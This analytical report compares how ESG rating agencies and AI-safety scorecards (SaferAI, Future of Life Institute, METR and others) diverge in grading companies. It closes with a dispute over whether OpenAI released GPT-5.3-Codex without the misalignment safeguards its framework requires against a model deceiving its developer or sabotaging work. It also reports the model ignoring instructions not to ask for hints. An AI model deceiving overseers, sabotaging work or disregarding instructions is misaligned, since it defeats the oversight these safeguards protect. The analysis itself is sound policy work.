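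Berg and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling every category so that the average company scores zero. If the average in the example is 50, A's scores become +30 and +10, and B's become −10, +10 and −30. The gap is still 26, but scope now contributes 6, measurement 18 and weight 2. Lobbying correctly counts against the company.

The earlier draft compares two ratings of Barrick Gold, a mining company. Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above average, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. Measurement accounted for 0.77 standard deviations of the gap, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. The agencies' different scores for executive pay made up about a third of the disagreement. KLD also scored Barrick much lower than Refinitiv did on business ethics, but higher on indigenous rights.

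### Mostly a disagreement about measurement

Across all pairs of raters, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. They calculated each share from how closely the gap due to that source moved with the total gap across the 924 companies. A share can be negative if one source tends to cancel out another.

| Pair of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
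|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The first row helps check the method. MSCI owns KLD, and the two ratings probably draw on very similar data, so they should differ mainly in what they cover, and they do.

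MSCI is also the only rater that explicitly scores how much each issue matters to a particular company, which inflates scope's average share of the divergence. In the ten pairs that don't include MSCI, measurement accounts for about 67% of the divergence, scope for 23% and weight for 10%.

The small share of disagreement due to weights is the most surprising result, because the raters have very different priorities. KLD gives the most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gives the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. But weights affect a company's total only if its scores differ across categories. If it scores 60 in every category, its total is 60 whatever the weights. If an agency gives a company similar scores in every category, many different weightings will therefore produce a similar total.

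Some of the disagreements about measurement are hard to excuse. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is public information, yet the correlation between raters on this category was only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores had a negative correlation, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Correlations averaged 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, lower than for the environment as a whole. Some of the disagreements cancel out when a rater adds categories together, so the total looks more reliable than the category scores.

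The exact shares depend on how broadly the researchers drew their categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. With 26 broader categories borrowed from a standards board, measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%. Under another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight played a minor part every time, so that finding is the most secure, while the exact 56% figure for measurement is less certain.

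### The rater effect

The scores an agency gives a company in different categories also tend to rise and fall together. An analyst who admires a company's treatment of its workers may also rate it more favorably on human rights and community relations. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, which psychologists know as the halo effect.

To measure the rater effect, the researchers tested how well they could predict scores in the categories that all the raters shared. The company being rated explained 22% of the variation on its own. Allowing each rater to have its own general view of each company raised this to 38%. When the researchers also accounted for each company's strengths and weaknesses in particular categories, the same step raised the figure from 47% to 62%. The rater effect therefore explains about 15% or 16% of the variation in category scores.

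For some agencies, a few categories predict nearly the whole rating. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explain 75% of the variation in total ratings. A long rubric may therefore contain fewer independent judgements than items, and adding items won't cancel an error that affects all of them in the same direction.

Berg and colleagues don't establish the cause. The effect may arise because agencies assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so that one person's opinion influences all of a company's scores. But it can also arise without biased analysts. S&P Global told the researchers that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator unless it answers the relevant question on their questionnaire, however well it performs. A company that ignores questionnaires would then get low scores across indicators from those raters and normal scores from the rest.

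### Why more disclosure may not help

The obvious remedy is to make companies publish more. If raters disagree because they are guessing, better information should bring them together.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that three major agencies' ratings diverged more for companies that disclosed more. The pattern held when they followed the same companies over time. It also held when they compared companies newly required by law to disclose more with companies that weren't. That makes it less likely that the pattern exists simply because controversial companies choose to disclose more.

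Disclosure increased disagreement more for outcomes than for policies, as *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also notes. Raters can easily agree that a company has a safety policy, but if it reports 12 serious injuries, one rater may compare that with the previous year, another with the rest of the industry and a third with the number of employees. Before the company published the figure, all three might have given it the same low score for not disclosing it.

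The finding is good reason not to expect disclosure to produce consensus, but it is a poor argument for secrecy. Raters who agree because none of them has any information are no more accurate than raters who disagree about real evidence. Berg and colleagues still recommend that regulators standardise what companies disclose, since this would at least give raters the same reliable facts. Standardising could resolve disagreements about who chairs the board, but probably not about how to interpret 12 injuries.

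### Changing scores and conflicted owners

One agency can also give the same company different scores for the same year. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared two copies of Refinitiv's historical ratings, downloaded two years apart, and found that many of the scores had changed. Refinitiv had changed its method and applied the new one to past years, and the median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy.

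The changes were large enough to alter research findings. In the rewritten data, companies with higher ESG scores had gone on to do better in the stock market, but the researchers found no such link in the original data that investors had seen at the time. They also found that Refinitiv kept changing past scores after the main revision.

Recalculating old scores lets users compare a company's record under one rubric. But if the new scores replace the old ones without a record of the originals, a rater could appear to have spotted a problem years before it did.

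Even one agency's current data can give different results. MSCI calculates a weighted average of a company's scores, then adjusts it to compare the company with others in its industry. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 29,572 monthly observations of large American companies to see whether higher-rated companies were less likely to suffer losses, volatility and high trading costs all at once when the market fell. In a month when the market dropped 5%, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation higher score differed by about one percentage point between the two versions. The paper describes this comparison as exploratory, but the result suggests that naming the rater may not be enough to identify the rubric.

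Berg and colleagues point out that investors usually pay for ESG ratings, while companies pay for their own credit ratings. A company therefore can't shop around for the most favorable ESG rating as it might for a credit rating. Ownership is another concern, though, because some credit rating firms now own ESG raters. In 2019, Moody's bought the agency now called Moody's ESG, and S&P Global bought the ratings business of RobecoSAM.

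Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, used these purchases as a natural experiment and found that the ESG agencies afterward gave higher ratings to companies that were already paying the new owner for credit ratings. The increase was larger for bigger customers, and the inflated ratings were worse at predicting future ESG news. Tang, Yan and Yao, in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that raters also gave better scores to companies that shared a major shareholder with them. The before-and-after comparison by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence of bias, because the companies were credit-rating customers before the owner had any influence over their ESG scores.

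### What companies do with conflicting grades

Berg and colleagues worried that companies would invest less in improvement if they couldn't tell which actions raters would reward. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) likewise describes rating discrepancies as discouraging companies that want to improve through green technology or better governance. A company can also pick one rater and work on that rater's score.

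Rudkin (2026), in *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies*, models this choice for investment funds, which receive ESG ratings based on what they own. A fund can put effort x into changes that both raters reward, or effort r into changes that raise one rater's score and lower the other's. Its two scores are

- rater 1: γx + δr
- rater 2: γx − δr

where γ = √(1 − Δ/2), δ = √(Δ/2), and Δ measures how far apart the raters' methods are. The similarity between the methods is 1 − Δ, so identical methods have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones a similarity of 0.

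As the raters' methods become less similar, γ shrinks and δ grows, so a fund's scores gain less from shared improvements and more from improvements targeted at one rater. In the basic version of Rudkin's model, where fees are fixed and some investors stay out of the market, each fund's effort is proportional to γ for shared improvements and δ for targeted ones. If similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, shared effort falls by about 9% (√0.75 / √0.9 ≈ 0.91) and targeted effort rises by 58% (√0.25 / √0.1 ≈ 1.58).

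When Rudkin also lets funds set their fees, greater disagreement lowers both raters' scores in the benchmark case, and fewer investors take part. Even the rater that a fund targets gives it a lower score, because the loss of shared improvement outweighs the gain from targeting.

This result is theoretical, and funds can change their scores by trading shares, which is much easier than changing how a factory runs. But some evidence supports the mechanism. Rudkin cites Gantchev and colleagues (2024), who found that fund managers changed their holdings to improve their sustainability ratings and sometimes accepted worse financial performance as a result. Choi and colleagues (2026) found that ESG funds were more likely to choose companies whose ratings had risen for purely mechanical reasons. This means a company can benefit from a higher rating even if its activities haven't changed.

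Disagreement among raters seems to have fairly small effects on financial markets. Quotb and colleagues (2026), also cited by Rudkin, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 1.3% fall in abnormal trading volume. Santander Asset Management describes a study in which moving from low to high disagreement raised volatility by only 0.03% to 0.04%. The effect of disagreement on companies' incentives is a stronger reason for concern.

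Making raters agree wouldn't necessarily improve companies' incentives. In Rudkin's model, the effort companies put into things both raters reward helps the environment or society only if those things are beneficial. If both raters rewarded glossy reports, closer agreement would lead companies to produce more of them.

### When raters are right to disagree

Investors want different things from an ESG rating. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Assaf and colleagues (2024), who found that some retail investors care most about the environment and others about social matters or governance. No single set of weights could suit them all, so raters who disagree may serve both an investor who wants to protect forests and one who wants to protect workers. Rudkin's model includes this benefit. In that model, greater agreement between raters improves overall welfare only if the improvements they jointly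 reward are valuable enough to society to make up for the lost variety.

Berg and colleagues accept that raters may legitimately differ in scope and weight. They consider differences in measurement a problem, at least for anyone who thinks ratings should rest on facts that others can check. On this view, more than half of the divergence they found is undesirable, because it comes from measurement.

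That criticism may be too harsh. The researchers treat it as a difference in measurement when one agency judges labour practices by how many workers leave and another by how many court cases the company faces. Neither agency is mistaken, but they have different ideas of what good labour practices are, which is at least partly a disagreement about values. The agencies' indicators rarely matched, so the researchers had to use broad categories, and some choices about what to count ended up under measurement. Their criticism is much stronger for categories like the separation of chair and chief executive, where one of the raters must often be wrong or out of date.

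An investor who dislikes a rater's weights can apply different ones if the rater publishes its indicators. If the rater sells only a total score, the investor can't tell whether a rating they disagree with reflects different values or a careless error.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves. They argue this would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and remove the incentive to find a better one. *Aggregate Confusion* recommends that regulators instead make raters sort their data into common categories. Investors could then replace one agency's emissions scores with another's, and agencies would have to compete on the quality of their measurements.

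### What the EU requires of raters

The European Union has followed some of this advice. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026, puts ESG raters under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. Agencies based in the EU need ESMA's authorisation to sell ratings there. Existing agencies had some months to apply, and small agencies can use a lighter regime for up to three years. Agencies based elsewhere have separate routes into the market. ESMA can inspect raters, fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover and withdraw their authorisation.

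Most of the rules deal with transparency and conflicts of interest. A rater must

- publish an overview of its methods, data sources and main assumptions;
- disclose the weights if it combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating;
- explain whether it is rating the risks a company faces, the company's effects on the world, or both;
- say whether the topics it covers match those in the EU's reporting standards for companies;
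- use methods that are rigorous, systematic and open to challenge, and review them at least once a year;
- give a company the chance to point out factual errors before issuing its first rating.

The rule about risks and effects addresses a common source of confusion. An oil company may be well protected against climate regulation and still do great harm to the climate, so one rater could give it a good score and another a bad one without disagreeing about any fact. The rule about topics is a step toward common categories, but it doesn't require raters to sort every indicator into them.

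The EU also bars a rater from selling consulting, audits or credit ratings through the same legal entity. This prevents an agency from advising a company on its ESG policies and then grading the result. The rule does less to reduce the bias that Li and colleagues found, because Moody's and S&P Global can still sell both ESG ratings and credit ratings through separate entities. The rater must identify and manage such conflicts, but its parent company can still earn money from the companies the rater grades.

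The regulation leaves the rubric to the rater. It sets no common list of indicators, no standard way to measure them and no official weights, and it forbids ESMA and other public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods. Raters A and B could both get authorisation and keep giving the same company 70 and 44, provided each explained how it reached its score.

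## Where the verdicts on AI developers diverge

OpenAI got 83.3% from Wang and colleagues, 33% from SaferAI and a C from the Future of Life Institute. Most of the difference comes from the standards the raters used. They agree much more on how the companies rank, but this is weak evidence because few companies appear on more than one scorecard and the raters borrow from one another.

### What OpenAI's three results measure

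| Rater | OpenAI's result | What the result measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 83.3% | The share of 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the White House promises, that OpenAI passed | What companies had published by the end of 2024 |
| SaferAI | 33% | How fully OpenAI's safety framework covers 65 criteria taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries | The framework of April 2025 |
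| Future of Life Institute | C (2.28 out of 4.3) | The average of experts' letter grades in six domains | Company documents, a survey, benchmarks and news reports up to June 2026 |

OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 indicators, and the resulting 83.3% is the only one of the three scores that measures a share of something it promised. OpenAI never promised to write a framework to the standard of the nuclear industry, so it broke no promise by scoring 33%. The 2.28 is a score on a letter-grade scale with a maximum of 4.3. Dividing the two gives 53%, but that isn't a meaningful share, because the step from F to D may be a larger or smaller improvement than the step from B to A.

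SaferAI's own data show how much the benchmark matters. In the latest version of the study by Stelling and colleagues, the peer ceiling, which combines the companies' best provisions, is 54%. Dividing OpenAI's 33% by that ceiling raises its score to about 61%, with no change to its framework or to the researchers' reading of it.

(An earlier version of the study put the ceiling at 51%, because it gave 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis. The latest figure for risk analysis is 39%. OpenAI's 28% had seemed to match the best that any combination of frameworks could offer, but it could in fact gain something there by copying its rivals.)

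A yes-or-no scale raises scores further. METR recorded which elements each of the same twelve frameworks contains, without grading them. Six of these elements are conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, a schedule for evaluations, some form of accountability and a policy on updates. The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all six, so a grader who used them as a checklist would give each company 100%. SaferAI's scores for these companies range from 18% to 34%. All twelve frameworks mention accountability, yet SaferAI's median score for risk governance is 20%.

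Weights can't explain much of the gap. SaferAI gave OpenAI 32% for risk identification, 28% for risk analysis, 38% for risk treatment and 35% for risk governance. Any weighting of these four scores produces a total between 28% and 38%.

OpenAI's standing among its competitors also changes far less than its score. OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, and its score was 97% of the highest in SaferAI's (33 / 34) and 86% of the highest in the institute's (2.28 / 2.66).

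The choice of benchmark probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues counted subjects such as the labelling of AI-generated images, which a safety framework doesn't need to cover. Their evidence also predates the OpenAI framework that SaferAI graded. But readers can learn little about how OpenAI compares with its rivals from the gap between its scores of 83 and 33.

### How well the rankings match

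Five companies appear both in SaferAI's study and in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

| Company | Institute's score | Rank among the five | SaferAI's score | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, the correlation is

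1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9.

This correlation is weak evidence because it covers only five companies. There are 120 ways to order them, and five of those orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a rater who ranked the companies at random would do this well about 4% of the time. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. SaferAI has Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, and if their order were reversed, the correlation would fall to 0.8.

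The choice of edition matters even more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06, which puts xAI fourth among the five and Meta last. With those ranks, the sum of d² is 6 and the correlation with SaferAI is only 0.7. The winter 2025 edition also put xAI ahead of Meta and gives the same correlation. Both editions are closer to the frameworks SaferAI graded, most of which date from 2025, so 0.7 is arguably the fairer figure.

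Some of xAI's later fall in the ranking may reflect real changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, from August 2025, did not. But xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, which left reviewers with less evidence in its favour. The ranking alone doesn't show whether a company fell because it became less safe or less cooperative.

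The correlation of 0.9 does not show that AI raters agree more than ESG raters, whose average correlation is 0.54. The ESG figure covers 924 companies, many of them hard to tell apart. The five AI developers include two that every rater puts near the top and one that both raters here put at the bottom, which makes most of the order easy to get right. Without xAI, the correlation across the remaining four would be 0.8.

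METR and SaferAI both reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies. Ranking these companies by how many of METR's six elements their frameworks contain gives a correlation of about 0.86 with SaferAI's ranking, even though six companies tie for first place. This crude count reproduces much of the order that SaferAI reached using 65 criteria and 780 scores. However, it can't separate the six leaders, and a different choice of elements might give a different correlation.

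Including the companies that appear on only one scorecard would probably lower the agreement. The institute ranks xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework. On safety frameworks alone, its reviewers gave xAI a D and the other two a D-. xAI ranks lower overall because of its grades for current harms and other matters that SaferAI doesn't assess.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

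SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that was last updated in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. (That both raters gave Google DeepMind 20% is a coincidence, since they were measuring different things.)

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counted. They graded only what companies commit to in their frameworks, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also consider model cards and safety research. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments to work out how a model could cause a catastrophe and to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary language, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

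The institute's grades mostly support this explanation. With each letter converted to its numerical value, Google DeepMind leads Meta by a total of about 5.4 points across the six domains. Safety frameworks account for only 0.3 of that, compared with 1.4 for information sharing, 1.3 for current harms, and 1.0 each for risk assessment and existential safety. These figures are approximate because the letters are rounded, but nearly all of the lead comes from domains SaferAI's study did not cover.

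Yet the explanation is incomplete, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's. If the whole disagreement were about research and model cards, it should disappear when both raters look at frameworks. The reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C- in summer 2026. The gap was much wider in winter 2025, at C+ and D+. The two companies got the same grade, a D+, only in summer 2025.

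Different weights could produce the remaining disagreement. SaferAI's four dimension scores are:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |

SaferAI weights the dimensions equally, which puts Meta ahead:

- Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25%
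- Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5%

Counting risk treatment twice puts Google DeepMind ahead:

- Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0%
- Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8%

SaferAI didn't publish these reweighted totals, which are a separate calculation from its rounded scores. The order changes once risk treatment makes up about 32% of the total instead of 25%. That weighting would be reasonable for someone who cares more about a company's planned safeguards than about how well it describes the danger. The institute's reviewers, who could choose their own weights, praised how Google DeepMind matches security levels to dangerous capabilities, and security is part of risk treatment.

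A few close calls by the graders could also change the order. SaferAI's 65 criteria each count for an average of 1/65 of the total, so raising a company from 25% to 50% on one typical criterion adds 25 / 65 ≈ 0.4 points. Two such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, which leads it by 0.75 points. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp, so Meta's lead is best read as a tie.

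First place also depends on the weights. If risk identification counted twice, OpenAI would beat Anthropic 33.0% to 32.6%. But no set of weights could put Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI ahead of OpenAI, because OpenAI scored higher than all three in every dimension.

### The same indicators and a different grade

The Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain comes closest to a controlled comparison between raters of AI developers, because the institute's reviewers graded developers using SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, which looks like a clear fail, while the institute's reviewers gave the company a B-.

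Much of this difference comes from the scales. SaferAI's 34% falls between its scores for partial treatment (25%) and moderate treatment with important gaps (50%). The institute gives a C to a basic framework that lists risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. A framework that SaferAI scores at 34% fits that description fairly well, so 34% is roughly equivalent to a C.

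SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both thought Meta did well at modelling how risks could lead to harm. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for this, which looks low but was the highest score of any company. The Future of Life Institute quotes praise for Meta's "strong threat modeling".

The remaining two-step difference, from a C to a B-, could reflect the reviewers' judgement or changes in the policy itself. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the reviewers read version 3.2. OpenAI's framework is a useful control because it hasn't changed since April 2025.

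| Company | SaferAI's score | Institute, summer 2025 | Institute, winter 2025 | Institute, summer 2026 | New text since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |

In winter 2025, the reviewers gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, one step above the C that SaferAI's scores suggest. A change of version can't explain that step, because Anthropic's version 2.2 was still in force. In the next edition, summer 2026, OpenAI's text and grade were unchanged, while Anthropic had rewritten its policy and rose to a B-. On this reading, the scales explain most of the contrast between 34% and B-, the reviewers' more generous judgement explains the step from C to C+, and Anthropic's new text explains the step from C+ to B-.

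OpenAI's grade rose from C to C+ between the two 2025 editions, though its framework hadn't changed. The reviewers may have changed their minds, or a tiny change in the average may have crossed a grade boundary. Either way, the institute's grades can move one step even when the text stays the same. The data therefore can't show that Anthropic's new policy deserved the higher grade it received.

The new text also includes a separate Anthropic policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to explain how the company meets legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues left it out because they considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive, while the institute gave its reviewers both. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and manipulation, which aren't separate risk categories in the scaling policy, and defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths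 or $1 billion in damage. SaferAI scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, so the framework's numbers could have helped Anthropic on either rubric.

Anthropic's rewritten policy was more detailed but less binding, and a single letter grade can't show both changes. Dropping the pause commitment that Williams and Freund describe should lower Anthropic's score under SaferAI's criteria for pausing development. But in version 3.2 Anthropic also promised a roughly annual outside check that it had followed its main procedures, which should help with governance. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still raised the company's grade.

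### What agreement is worth when raters share a rubric

If two raters use the same list of indicators, a mistake in the list affects both of them. Suppose each rater's verdict reflects three things: the company's real quality, errors built into the shared list and the rater's own errors. If these contribute Q, S and E to the variation in scores, and don't depend on one another, then

correlation between the raters = (Q + S) / (Q + S + E).

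With Q = 2, S = 1 and E = 1, the raters' scores have a correlation of 3 / 4 = 0.75, but only 2 / 4 = 50% of the variation in either rater's scores reflects real quality. If the raters had used separate lists with unrelated errors of the same size, the correlation would have been 0.5, giving readers a more accurate picture. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how large the shared errors are in AI scorecards. But if SaferAI's list rewarded the wrong things, SaferAI and the institute would agree more closely than real quality justifies.

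One likely shared weakness is that Stelling and colleagues check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The institute's reviewers had some freedom to correct for this. For example, they called Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate, despite praising its threat modelling. So their verdict has some independent value, though less than if they had also chosen what to look for.

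Like SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute borrows from others. It uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research in its existential safety domain, where Google DeepMind got a D and Meta an F. AI Lab Watch and the institute both rank Google DeepMind above Meta, but counting them as two independent votes against SaferAI's one would count some of the same research twice.

Shared indicators, however, make disagreement more informative. When two ESG raters differ over a company, they may have looked at different things. SaferAI and the institute were supposed to look at the same four aspects of each framework, so their disagreement about Google DeepMind and Meta must come mainly from how they scored those aspects, how they weighted them or which texts they read.

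Even here, the reviewers considered more than frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, but the reviewers gave them a D- in this domain partly because they have safety teams. Google DeepMind's reputation for research may also have raised the grade for its framework. This would be the rater effect, which is a fault in the grading. However, a stronger emphasis on risk treatment would produce the same ranking and would be legitimate.

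### Errors, different questions and the missing data

Some of the errors are easy to identify. OpenAI gets a C+ in the institute's text instead of the C in its table. Axios reported the C, which fits the institute's grade boundaries, since a C+ starts at 2.3. The grading sheets that reviewers received on 3 June describe version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had replaced it with version 3.3 on 26 May. SaferAI's earlier figure for the peer ceiling also appears to have been a mistake. None of these errors changes a company's rank, and outsiders could find them because the raters published so much of their working.

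OpenAI's scores of 83.3% and 33% differ mostly because they measure different things. A company can keep most of a modest set of promises and still have a framework that falls far short of what nuclear regulators would expect. AI Lab Watch's low score for Meta and SaferAI's higher one can also both be right, because a company can write a relatively specific framework but do little safety research. Averaging such scores would hide the differences that make them useful.

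The disagreement over Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks is harder to classify because the institute collects only one grade per company for the whole domain. If reviewers graded each of the four indicators separately and stated their weights, the institute would need only 20 average grades to cover five companies. The disagreement could then be divided, as it is for ESG ratings, into differences in scope, measurement and weight. Scope would explain little of it because both raters use the same indicators, so mainly measurement and weight would remain.

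If reviewers graded Google DeepMind above Meta only on risk treatment and gave that dimension extra weight, they would be expressing a different priority. If they graded it higher on all four dimensions, including risk analysis, where SaferAI gives Meta 27% and Google DeepMind 21%, the cause would be measurement or a rater effect. Reviewers could then help separate these two causes by grading extracts with the company names removed. The test would be imperfect because experts would recognise some of the wording, but a large change in the grades would still be strong evidence of a rater effect.

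The evidence on Anthropic lacks grades for versions 2.2 and 3.2 of its framework from the same reviewers at the same time. Reviewers could grade both together and regrade OpenAI's unchanged framework to check for drift in grading. A SaferAI score for version 3.2 would show whether Anthropic also improved under SaferAI's more detailed rubric.

SaferAI's consistency also needs testing. Its researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so their final agreement is little evidence of how often two people working separately would agree. A second team could score 78 of the 780 items, chosen at random, without seeing the original results. If the teams typically differed by one step on the scale, differences of a point or two in the totals would mean very little.

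Grading more companies would help most in comparing the rankings. The institute's reviewers could grade the other seven frameworks in SaferAI's study, from G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Grading G42's framework would be especially informative, because SaferAI helped write it and then ranked it third, and no other scorecard discussed here covers it.

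## How developers shape the criteria and the evidence

Raters grade developers against frameworks that the developers wrote, mostly using evidence that the developers released. A developer can therefore change its grade without changing how safely it works. It can interpret an unclear rule in its own favour, revise a rule it is about to break, word its promises so loosely that it can hardly break them, or choose which facts outsiders see.

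Each of these can also be innocent. Rules do turn out to be ambiguous, and a company that never revised its framework would be stuck with its early mistakes. Outsiders can rarely prove a company's motive, but they can often establish what it did, when, and what it told the public.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and applied its cyber safeguards as a precaution.

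Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, in case the model deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The group alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

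OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, in a note saying it had "recently realized" that the wording was unclear. The public therefore learned of the condition when the model came out. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

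### Three readings of one rule

The OpenAI framework includes the words "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. Other parts of the framework support both sides.

In OpenAI's favour, it chooses safeguards by first identifying how a risk could plausibly arise in a particular deployment. If a misaligned model can cause severe harm only by acting alone for a long time, a model that can't act alone for that long doesn't need misalignment safeguards. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating always triggered those safeguards.

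The critics can reply that the entry would still matter for biology, where a High rating doesn't trigger misalignment safeguards by itself. They can also argue that a condition about autonomy would naturally have gone in the list of safeguards, where OpenAI put other limits. The list requires protection against misuse "for external deployment" and against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. Its author had no stake in the dispute, which began ten months later, but a passing remark is only weak evidence of what the rule means.

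On a third reading, a High cyber rating always triggers the duty, but OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. An appendix to the framework supports this reading. It lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and one of them is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. It suggests supporting this claim with tests showing that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model".

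| Reading | What triggers the duty | Where this left OpenAI in February |
|---|---|---|
| The critics' | A High cyber rating | Probably in breach, because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for a report on these safeguards |
| OpenAI's | A High cyber rating and long-range autonomy | In compliance, if the model lacked that autonomy |
| The appendix's | A High cyber rating, though OpenAI can meet the duty by showing a lack of autonomy | In doubt, because OpenAI had no robust tests of autonomy |

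The third reading fits the framework best because it gives both the unconditional list and the remark about autonomy a purpose. It also makes the dispute a question of fact.

The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, and in Irregular's other tests it often gave up or asked for hints although its instructions told it not to. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since a model must carry out an entire severe attack without human direction,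 including deceiving people where necessary.

OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right, but the company used a different burden of proof for each half of its rule. It applied safeguards for cyber ability because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. It withheld them for autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model was dangerous, while admitting that it lacked robust tests and relied on substitutes. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, even its own reading of the rule would have required the safeguards.

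Nobody has publicly settled whether OpenAI broke the law. When Nolan asked, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A scorecard could fairly record that OpenAI released the model with monitoring it considered inadequate for this purpose and announced a narrower reading of its rule at the same time, but not that a violation has been proven.

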